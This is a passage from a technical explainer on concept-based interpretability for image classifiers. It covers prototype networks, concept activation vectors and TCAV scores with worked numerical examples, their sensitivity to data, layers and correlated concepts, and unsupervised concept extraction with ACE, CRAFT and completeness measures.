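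Some other designs illustrate each prototype with several patches so that a person can look for what they have in common, though the person still has to guess the shared property. Others learn separate prototypes for colour and for other visual features. To address the problem they found, Hoffmann and colleagues trained on altered images, which they report makes the similarities more robust but reduces accuracy.

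Prototypes can also represent the background. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches closest to such prototypes usually came from several classes, so they removed these prototypes automatically. This does not work when a background occurs in only one class, such as water behind a species of duck. In later systems, people reject bad prototypes, or a model trained on people's preferences reselects prototypes. According to Elhadri and colleagues, selecting prototypes this way can reduce accuracy if the network relies on features that people do not expect. It is also difficult when one prototype represents several things.

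When each class has a fixed number of prototypes, many are redundant because related species share features such as a yellow beak. Researchers have responded by merging similar prototypes, sharing them between classes or arranging them in a tree. Fewer prototypes make an explanation easier to read, but a larger number lets the network learn more meaningful ones. There is still no method for finding the best number.

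Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 45 papers published between 2019 and 2024, 37 of which dealt with images. They found that part-prototype models are still often less accurate than ordinary networks, take longer to train and handle noise poorly. The models can't count how often a part occurs or represent how parts relate to one another, so two misplaced wings count the same as two in the right places. Researchers also have no agreed way to evaluate the explanations, and rarely test them with experts on real tasks. One study that asked people to judge the matches found that their judgments of similarity clearly differed from the networks' measure of it.

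Randomness in training can also lead two networks with the same design and data to learn different prototypes, so a user may get a different explanation for the same photograph after the network is retrained.

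## Computing a concept vector from labelled examples

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a property that the user chooses in advance, whereas with neighbours and prototypes the user has to guess which property the images share. To compute a CAV, the user picks a concept, such as "striped", collects images that show it, and finds the direction in activation space that separates them from other images. The user can then test whether stripes raise a class score and find the images that match "striped" most closely.

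*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a test called TCAV (testing with CAVs). The method works on a trained network without retraining it, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

### From two sets of images to one vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect concept images, such as photographs of striped objects, and non-concept images, usually photographs picked at random.
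2. Run both sets through the network and save each image's activation vector at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activation vectors apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights as the CAV.

Like a class score, a linear classifier's total is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The classifier labels an image "concept" if the total is positive. The points where the total is zero form the boundary between the two labels, which is a line if the layer has two neurons, a plane if it has three and a hyperplane if it has more. The weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, which points towards the concept images. Scaling the normal to length 1 keeps only its direction.

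Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its average activation vector is (3, 1) for striped images and (1, 1) for images without stripes. The simplest linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between these averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. The boundary's normal is the difference between the averages, (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. This is the concept vector for "striped", and it points toward higher activation of the first neuron.

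The concept sets can be small. For one of their tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

To find out whether the concept affects a class, TCAV asks how the class score would change if an image's activation vector moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. Write f(x) for the activation vector of image x, h for the function that turns this vector into the class score, and v for the CAV. The directional derivative is

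S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the limit is for ε approaching zero. The gradient ∇h is with respect to the activations, so it has one entry per neuron. If the gradient in the example is (1, −1), the first neuron raises the class score and the second lowers it. The derivative along (1, 0) is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = +1, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the score by about 0.1.

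This result is for one image. The TCAV score covers a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of the class)

If the derivative for "striped" is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means it does so for almost none.

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the 80 positive derivatives are all 0.01 and the 20 negative ones are all −5. The score is still 0.8, although the average derivative is about −1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives, which would suggest that the concept lowers the model's output for this class rather than raising it.

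At the last hidden layer, the gradient of a class score is the vector of weights for that class, which is the same for every image. The directional derivatives along the concept vector are therefore all equal, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Scores between 0 and 1 can occur only at earlier layers, where the gradient depends on the image.

### Testing whether a vector means anything

A linear classifier trained on any two sets of images, even two random ones, produces a CAV, so a CAV may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues compute it many times, typically 500, with a new random set of non-concept images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept with no consistent influence. In one layer of an ImageNet network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

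Another way to set the baseline is with random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained to separate one random set of images from another. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use the average TCAV score of these vectors instead of 0.5. This is safer when some derivatives are exactly zero, because the TCAV score counts zeros as if they were negative, which lowers the baseline below 0.5.

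A concept can pass the test even if its influence is small. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily. A vector that passes may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. If most of the striped objects were also black and white, every repetition would use those same objects, and a consistent score could be due to the colours.

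### Turning the vector back into examples

People can check what a CAV stands for by looking at the images that match it best. Kim and colleagues sort images by the cosine between the CAV and each image's activation vector, then show those at the top and bottom. They leave out the images they used to compute the CAV.

A CAV computed from ImageNet photographs labelled "CEO" ranked photographs of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, which probably match the suits and ties in the "CEO" photographs. Similarly, a CAV for "model women" ranked photographs of neckties, and the top three showed women wearing them. Such a ranking can reveal a bias in the concept images that is not apparent from the concept's name, but the top few images may not show everything the vector responds to.

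The ranking shows which images lie in the direction of the CAV. It doesn't involve the class score, so it doesn't show whether the classifier's later layers use that direction.

### Decoding, sensitivity and reliance

Results about CAVs often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A concept can be decoded from a layer if a linear classifier recognises it in images that were not used to train that classifier. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of such classifiers at each layer and found that colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while objects became easier in later layers. But the network might carry this information without using it. In the example with the gradient (1, −1), a concept that moves images along (1, 1) could be perfectly decodable, but the derivative of the class score in that direction would be proportional to 1 − 1 = 0, so the concept wouldn't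 affect the score.

The output is sensitive to a concept if a small step along the CAV changes the class score, which the directional derivative measures. However, the step is taken in activation space, and it may not correspond to any real change to an image.

The model relies on a concept if changing the concept in the images would change its predictions. Sensitivity to the concept does not guarantee this. For example, a concept that affects only the toy network's fourth neuron, which adds equally to "cat" and "dog", has a derivative of +1 for "cat" on every image and so gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. But it never changes the probabilities. To establish reliance, researchers have to alter the images or the network and check whether the predictions change.

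### TCAV on ImageNet networks, captions and eye scans

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results agreed with common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras. Of the concepts they tested for "dumbbell", arms were the most important. "Female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had a class for gender. These results are plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody knows how much the networks relied on these concepts.

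Kim and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check the scores. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different shares of wrong captions. Each network could learn to classify using the picture, the caption or both. To find out which each one used, they tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly.

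For cabs, all four networks mostly used the picture, and its TCAV score was high for all of them. For cucumbers, the networks used the picture more as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score also rose. This is good evidence because removing the captions tests reliance without using CAVs. But the experiment covers one small, artificial task with concepts that are easy to tell apart.

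They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for. For level 1, the score was unexpectedly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and this high score suggested a possible reason. A doctor who saw the result said she would want the model to give this sign less importance at level 1.

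### How the non-concept images change the answer

A CAV points away from the non-concept images as much as it points towards the concept images. If the two-neuron example keeps the same network and concept images but uses other non-concept images, with a mean of (2, −1), the difference of the means becomes (1, 2), or (1, 2)/√5 after scaling. (Activations can be negative if the program reads them before the layer turns negative sums into zero.) The derivative is then (1 − 2)/√5 = −0.45, so stripes now seem to lower the class score, although they seemed to raise it with the original non-concept images.

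The ranking of images changes too. These are the cosines of three images with each vector:

| Image | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 2)/√5 |
|---|---|---|
| P (4, 1) | **0.97** | 0.65 |
| Q (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| R (1, 3) | 0.32 | **0.99** |

The order is completely reversed, so a person would see different images as the best examples of "striped".

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on both sets of images. If the vector is a difference of means, its expected value is μ₂ − μ₁, where μ₂ is the true mean of the concept activations and μ₁ is that of the non-concept activations. Changing the source of the non-concept images changes μ₁, and collecting more images from the new source does not undo the change.

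Schnoor and colleagues also constructed a worst case using a network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a sign for each of three classes and optimised the CAV to push the derivatives for that class away from the chosen sign. The derivatives moved as intended, and the TCAV scores changed with them. Because this attack manipulates the vector in activation space, it does not show how much an ordinary choice of photographs would change the scores.

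Analysts can also choose the non-concept images to control what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues use images of related concepts to compute what they call a relative CAV. For example, separating striped textures from dotted and meshed ones gives a vector for what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. If the non-concept images are random photographs instead, the vector may represent texture in general.

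Nicolson and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate (chance is 50 per cent) when the non-concept images were random, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when experts had labelled those images as lacking the feature. Classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have no medical meaning, were 80 to 90 per cent accurate. A vector from a classifier that is barely better than guessing is unlikely to represent the medical feature well.

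*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) finds that explanations also depend strongly on the probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. It concludes that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset. Summarising this work, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) adds that two probe datasets can yield CAVs for the same concept with a low cosine similarity. The 2022 paper also reports that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network can recognise a bedroom more easily than a lamp, for example, the presence of a lamp is a doubtful explanation for why it classified an image as a bedroom.

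### Random variation between runs

CAVs vary with the random images used to compute them, even when those images come from the same source. Wenkmann and Garreau measured how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random images, N, grows. For each of several values of N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 CAVs, each with a different set of random images, and added up the variances of the vector entries. They repeated this ten times, on networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

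In all cases, the variance fell roughly as 1/N, a rate they also proved for several kinds of linear classifier under mild assumptions. Ten times as many random images therefore give about a tenth of the variance.

Their analysis keeps the concept images fixed. The formula from Schnoor and colleagues for a difference of means includes both sources of variation:

covariance of the CAV = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

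Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations in the non-concept and concept sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in those sets. Suppose a neuron has a variance of 4 in both sets and there are 50 concept images. With 50 random images, the variance of the CAV's entry for this neuron is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. With 5,000 random images, it is 0.0008 + 0.08, or about 0.081. Adding random images can at most halve the variance, because the other half comes from the 50 concept images.

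Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, although the CAV kept becoming more stable. They attribute this mostly to images whose true derivative is close to zero. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, and for these images a tiny error in the CAV can flip the sign. The extreme case is the last hidden layer, where all the derivatives are equal. If their true value is zero, the score jumps between 0 and 1 at random however large N is, with a variance of 0.25.

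Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s. In the extreme case, where a single run's score has a variance of 0.25, averaging 50 runs reduces the variance to 0.005 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.07. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random images each to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable vector, they recommend computing a single difference of means with as many random images as possible, which is also much faster than training a classifier.

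They acknowledge that a stable vector can still be inaccurate. With enough images, the vector in the two-neuron example would settle at either (1, 0) or (1, 2)/√5, depending on where the non-concept images came from.

### Contradictory results from different layers

Computing a CAV requires choosing a layer, and Nicolson and colleagues show that the results can depend on the choice. They first asked whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect on a network. For this to be true, adding the earlier layer's CAV to an image's activations and then computing the later layer would always have to produce the same activations as adding the later layer's CAV directly.

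They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers has an unusual form, the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along the CAV. An ordinary layer doesn't have this form. Suppose a neuron turns negative sums into zero, and a step along the earlier CAV adds 1 to its sum. The neuron's activation rises by 1 for an image whose sum goes from 3 to 4, but stays at zero for an image whose sum goes from −3 to −2, so no single vector in the later layer can produce both changes.

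To measure how often TCAV scores disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers where the score was above the baseline from random CAVs:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the baseline − 0.5)|

The consistency is 1 if all four of a network's layers are on the same side of the baseline, 0.5 if three are on one side and one on the other, and 0 if two are on each side.

They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 16 concepts and 6 classes. They also tested a network trained on Elements, their own dataset of artificial images containing shapes with various colours and textures. The average consistency was 0.87 for ImageNet and 0.84 for Elements, so the layers mostly agreed. But 14 per cent of the ImageNet results and 23 per cent of the Elements results had a consistency of 0.5 or less.

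In the Elements network, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although a linear classifier could recognise crosses at every layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. In the ImageNet network, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but seemed to have no influence at earlier ones. High decoding accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a sensitivity result will hold at another layer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers and suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept.

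### Entangled concepts and concepts in one place

One vector can represent several concepts at once. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with three versions of the Elements dataset. In the original, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, but they could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the last it was almost as high as the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept.

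They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the original version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, as they should. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" had a high score too. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used redness and conclude that the score is misleading. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red to recognise a striped triangle, but red may still have slightly raised the class score. That would have been reasonable to learn from a dataset in which only triangles were red.

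Concepts that exclude each other are also linked. The CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities, because each shape had only one colour. The vector for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green".

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the images. If every striped object in the concept images is on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. For convolutional networks, Nicolson and colleagues detect this by arranging the CAV's entries in the layer's spatial grid and computing the length of the vector formed by the entries at each position. Positions with a length near zero contribute almost nothing to the derivative.

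They also used such vectors deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, but the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from the baseline. A single CAV for "striped" would not have shown that the network treats the two sides differently.

### Pattern-based CAVs

The normal of a linear classifier is the direction that best separates two sets of images, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose brightness has nothing to do with stripes but moves activation vectors along (−2, 1), and that both sets contain dark, medium and bright images:

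| Brightness | Striped | Not striped |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | (4, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Medium | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Bright | (2, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |

Adding stripes always changes the activations by (2, 0), so the direction of the concept is (1, 0). But the first neuron alone does not separate the sets, because the bright striped image and the dark plain one both have a first activation of 2. A classifier can cancel out the brightness by adding twice the second activation to the first, which gives 5 for every striped image and 3 for every other image. The classifier with the widest gap between the sets therefore has the normal (1, 2)/√5. If the gradient is (1, −1), the derivative along this normal is −0.45, while the derivative along the concept's direction is +1.

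Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated variation a distractor and propose pattern-based CAVs to avoid it. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations, while a pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label. With two labels, the pattern-based CAV is the difference between the two mean activations, which is (2, 0) here because the brightness averages out.

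To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. They took the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction of the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network and three datasets, pattern-based CAVs had a higher cosine similarity to this direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, the most common linear classifier for this purpose. Part of this advantage comes from how the true direction was defined, because a difference of means estimates the average difference between such pairs.

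A more independent test used artificial birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a certain beak, and all other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part and the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but fell short of that for ResNet-18. With ordinary CAVs, it fell short for all three networks.

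Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to remove shortcuts by retraining networks with a penalty on the derivative along the CAV. In one experiment, they first trained networks to associate timestamps with melanoma. Before the correction, 62 per cent of the relevance in VGG-16's heat maps fell on the timestamp. This share fell to between 54 and 60 per cent with ordinary CAVs, and to 26 per cent with a pattern-based CAV. It hardly changed for the other two networks with either kind of CAV. But when every test image had a timestamp, the accuracy of ResNet-18 rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, and to 60 per cent at most with ordinary CAVs. The correction also lowered its accuracy on images without timestamps from 84 to 76 per cent.

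These experiments changed the networks and measured the effect on predictions, so they are better evidence that a network relies on a concept than a TCAV score alone. Pahde and colleagues point out that ordinary CAVs are still better for detecting whether a concept is present in an image, because that task depends on separating the two sets.

The two kinds of vector can be similar. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave similar CAVs. Schnoor and colleagues partly explain this with a proof about ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. When the penalty is strong and the sets are equal in size, ridge regression gives almost the same direction as the difference of means. A weak penalty lets the classifier cancel out distractors. The disagreement between CAVs may therefore depend on the strength of the penalty, which many users never check.

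Pattern-based CAVs remove the effect of distractors that vary in the same way in both sets, but they can't correct for a difference between the sets. For example, if the striped photographs are brighter on average, the difference of the means includes brightness. The earlier example in which the derivative changed from +1 to −0.45 used a difference of means throughout.

### ICON and correlated concepts

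Concepts often occur together in medical data. If a network that predicts a brain disease relies on a patient's sex, income might appear important only because it is correlated with sex. Any method that tests one concept at a time can make this mistake. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts should be analysed together.

ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they differ from image to image. Suppose sex explains 50 per cent of the variance, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex but no effect of its own. If tested alone, income would still seem to explain 0.6² × 50 = 18 per cent. ICON assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor, so ideally it would assign 50 per cent to sex and none to income, and count the other 50 per cent as unexplained.

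The method uses partial least squares to combine the concepts and the outcome (the label the network predicts) into components that are related to the activations and uncorrelated with one another. It then calculates how much variance each component explains and divides that variance among the concepts and the outcome. All the shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1, so results from different layers are comparable.

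Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the importance of 100 concepts, 85 of which had none. They used 90 networks and compared ICON with seven alternatives, including ordinary and pattern-based CAVs. The error in the table is the share of importance assigned to the wrong concepts, from 0 to 1:

| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last before the output | **0.34** | 0.52 |
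| Last before the output | **0.22** | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | **0.14** |

ICON did better inside the network, but still misplaced between a fifth and a third of the importance. Much of the difference came from irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that ICON gave them hardly changed. The importance from a linear probe, a classifier that tests whether a concept can be decoded, rose by a factor of 8 to 12.

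In a second test, Rane and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on images in which between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanomas had an artificial microscope border. As this share grew, the networks relied more on the border, and its importance at the output, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0 to 43 per cent.

They then examined the network that had never seen the border, using sets of test images in which the border was increasingly common among melanomas. This network couldn't have learned to rely on the border. ICON gave the border less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12 per cent. The scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high. In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, pattern-based CAVs gave the timestamp about 9 per cent, and ordinary ones gave it between 0.5 and 11 per cent, depending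 on the test images. Pattern-based CAVs therefore do not solve the problem of correlated concepts.

When ICON finds that a concept explains a high share of the variance at a single early layer, this is evidence that the network encodes the concept. Only the way the share changes through the later layers suggests whether the network relies on it. The border explained part of the variance in the early layers of the network trained without it, because it was visible in the test images. Its share faded in that network's later layers, but remained large up to the output in a network that had learned the shortcut.

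The rule of giving shared variance to the strongest contributor can also assign credit wrongly. If a network relies on two correlated concepts, the weaker one may receive too little credit. If the network relies on something nobody has labelled, a labelled concept that correlates with it may receive the credit. A large share of unexplained variance may mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the network represents the listed concepts in a way that a linear method can't capture.

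## Finding concept vectors without labels

A CAV can only represent a property that somebody thought of testing. If a network recognises basketball by the players' jerseys, testing "ball", "hoop" and "court" won't reveal that. Unsupervised methods instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns, without concept labels, and return a vector for each one. A person then looks at the images that best match each vector and names the pattern, if a name fits.

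A concept found this way is implicit, because the direction is present in the activations before anyone names it. As with a CAV, the later layers may not use this direction, so these methods also need to measure each concept's effect on the prediction.

### Splitting activations into vectors and coefficients

To find the vectors, a program runs n images, or pieces of images, through the network and stacks their activation vectors at one layer into a matrix A. Each row is an image and each column is a neuron. The program then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

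A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concept vectors. Each row of U contains k coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in one image. The program chooses U and V to minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of UVᵀ.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main methods all solve this problem under different constraints:

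- K-means allows one coefficient of 1 per image and sets the rest to zero. Each image therefore has exactly one concept, and the concept vectors are the averages of the clusters.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another. It gives the smallest possible error for a given k, but its vectors and coefficients can be negative, even at a layer whose activations never are.
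- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts can add up but never cancel out, so the vectors tend to represent parts of an image.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients with a small neural network and keeps most of them at zero. It often has more concept vectors than the layer has neurons.

PCA has another weakness when all the images come from one class. It finds directions in which the images differ, so it may miss a dog's head if every photograph shows one.

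### Factorising a small matrix by hand

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and four image crops have these activations:

| Crop | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stripes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, bold stripes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, grass | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, stripes and grass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For NMF with two concepts, we can use crop 1, (2, 1, 0), as the first vector. Crop 2 is twice this vector, so it doesn't require another. Crop 3, (0, 1, 2), is not a multiple of the first vector, so we use it as the second. Crop 4 is the sum of the two. The coefficients of the four crops are therefore (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the error is zero. For a larger matrix, a computer starts with a rough guess and alternates between improving the coefficients and improving the vectors.

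K-means with two clusters groups crop 1 with crop 2 and crop 3 with crop 4. The cluster averages are (3, 1.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 2), and the squared error is 5, compared with a total of 42 for the squared activations. K-means assigns crop 4 only to the grass cluster, although it contains as much of the stripe vector as crop 1.

PCA without mean subtraction also reaches zero error, but its vectors are about (0.81, 0.53, 0.24) and (−0.42, 0.23, 0.88). The first blends stripes with grass, and the second contrasts them. Crop 2 has a coefficient of −1.2 on the second vector, and a negative amount of this concept is hard to picture.

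NMF does not always separate concepts this neatly. Suppose every crop showed both stripes and grass, with activations such as (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2). The stripe and grass vectors would still reproduce these crops exactly, but so would using the two crops' own activations as the concept vectors. Both solutions have zero error, so minimizing the error does not favor the one that separates stripes from grass.

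Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the first three methods on real classifiers, using the last hidden layer and 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative error | Share of zero coefficients | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | **0.54** | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | **0.95** | **0.08** |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

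The order was the same on two other networks. They recommend NMF as a compromise, since it reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA and its vectors change much less when the data changes. But an error of 0.57 is large, and it rose to 0.75 on one of the other networks.

### Clustering image segments with ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, the best-known method that uses k-means. It explains one class at a time:

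1. Take 50 training images of the class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and save its activation vector at a late layer.
3. Sort the activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each.
4. Discard clusters that are too small or come from only a few images.
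5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept images.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 on 100 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle was important but the asphalt was not.

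They tested whether the concepts affect predictions by removing them from images. When the five most important concepts were removed, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly. This is strong evidence that scattered pieces of zebra skin, for example, are enough for the network to classify an image as a zebra.

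But ACE discards most of its segments. Three segmentations of 50 images produce about 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them, in 25 clusters of up to 40. A rare feature that matters for a few predictions could easily be among those discarded.

### Factorising crops with CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaces k-means with NMF, so one piece of an image can contain several concepts. It also replaces the segments with rectangular crops, because the filling around a segment could affect the activations and many networks are already trained on crops.

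CRAFT uses the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. It computes the activation vectors of random crops from these images, factorises the vectors into concepts, and illustrates each concept with the crops with the largest coefficients for it.

Some concepts are hard to understand because late layers merge different things. For these, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the largest coefficients and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. A concept for "parachute" might then split into several sub-concepts. To test whether this helps, Fel, Picard and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which belonged to a different concept from the same class. The 37 non-experts found the odd one out 61 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 67 per cent for the sub-concepts. Among 36 machine-learning experts, the figures were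 70 and 75 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Explaining a single prediction

Once the concept vectors are fixed, the program explains a new image by computing its activation vector and finding the non-negative combination of concept vectors that best reproduces it. It then measures how much each concept affects the class score and displays the concepts that affect it most, with their example crops.

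Suppose the query has the activation vector (1, 5, 3), and the concept vectors are stripes (2, 1, 0) and grass (0, 1, 2) from the example above. The best coefficients are 1 for stripes and 2 for grass, which give (2, 3, 4). The part the concepts can't reproduce is (−1, 2, −1).

If the layer is the last hidden one and the weights for "zebra" are (1, 2, −1), the query's score can be divided in the same way:

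| Part of the activation vector | Coefficient | Points per unit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | | | 4 |
| Total | | | 8 |

Grass has a larger coefficient than stripes but no effect on the score, so ranking the concepts by coefficient would put grass first. Only a ranking by effect, which would put stripes first, shows what matters for this class.

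The remainder contributes half the score, although it accounts for only 17 per cent of the query's squared length. A small reconstruction error can therefore leave a large part of a decision unexplained, and a display of striped crops would not show this.

At earlier layers, a concept's effect is no longer a simple product. CRAFT estimates it with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector, runs the rest of the network and records the class score, repeating this many times. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance in the score that would remain if all the other multipliers stayed fixed, divided by the total variance. If one concept adds at most 4 points to the score, another adds at most 2, and they don't interact, their variances are in the ratio 16 to 4, so the indices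 are 0.8 and 0.2.

In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. At the last hidden layer, random multipliers aren't necessary. In their 2023 comparison, Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that ordering concepts by the points in the table above gives the best possible result in this kind of removal test.

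Explanations of single predictions are most useful for mistakes. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT found that the two concepts with the most influence on this prediction were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when clearing snow. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that a network labelled an orange "lemon" because of a concept for peel texture, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of a concept for wedge shapes. The concept names are guesses based on example crops, but the concepts' effects on the score are computed from the network.

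### Completeness

Importance scores rank the concepts in a list without showing whether the list is long enough. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure of how much of a network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

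To calculate it, they take the dot product of each part of an input with each concept vector and set small values to zero. A small added network learns to turn these numbers back into activations, which the remaining layers of the original network use to make the prediction.

In one experiment, they explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy. Four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. Chance is 50 per cent, so accuracy using only the concepts must have been about 89 per cent, because (0.89 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) is about 0.97.

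Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and a single concept may add nothing without the others. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing only one concept leaves the output at 50:50, so its completeness is 0, while the completeness of the pair is 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts with Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added. Here each concept adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each receives 0.5.

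They also find concepts by adjusting the concept vectors to increase completeness, while keeping each vector close to its nearest image patches and different from the other vectors. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at the patches nearest to the concept vectors identified all five relevant shapes on average, compared with 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. Only eight people assessed each method, and real photographs rarely contain such clearly separate concepts.

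Completeness measures accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with the network, so a set of concepts can be complete and still fail to reproduce the network's mistakes. A high score can also come from the added network combining the concepts in ways that the original network does not. Yeh and colleagues also note that a complete set may make no sense to people.

### Sparse autoencoders

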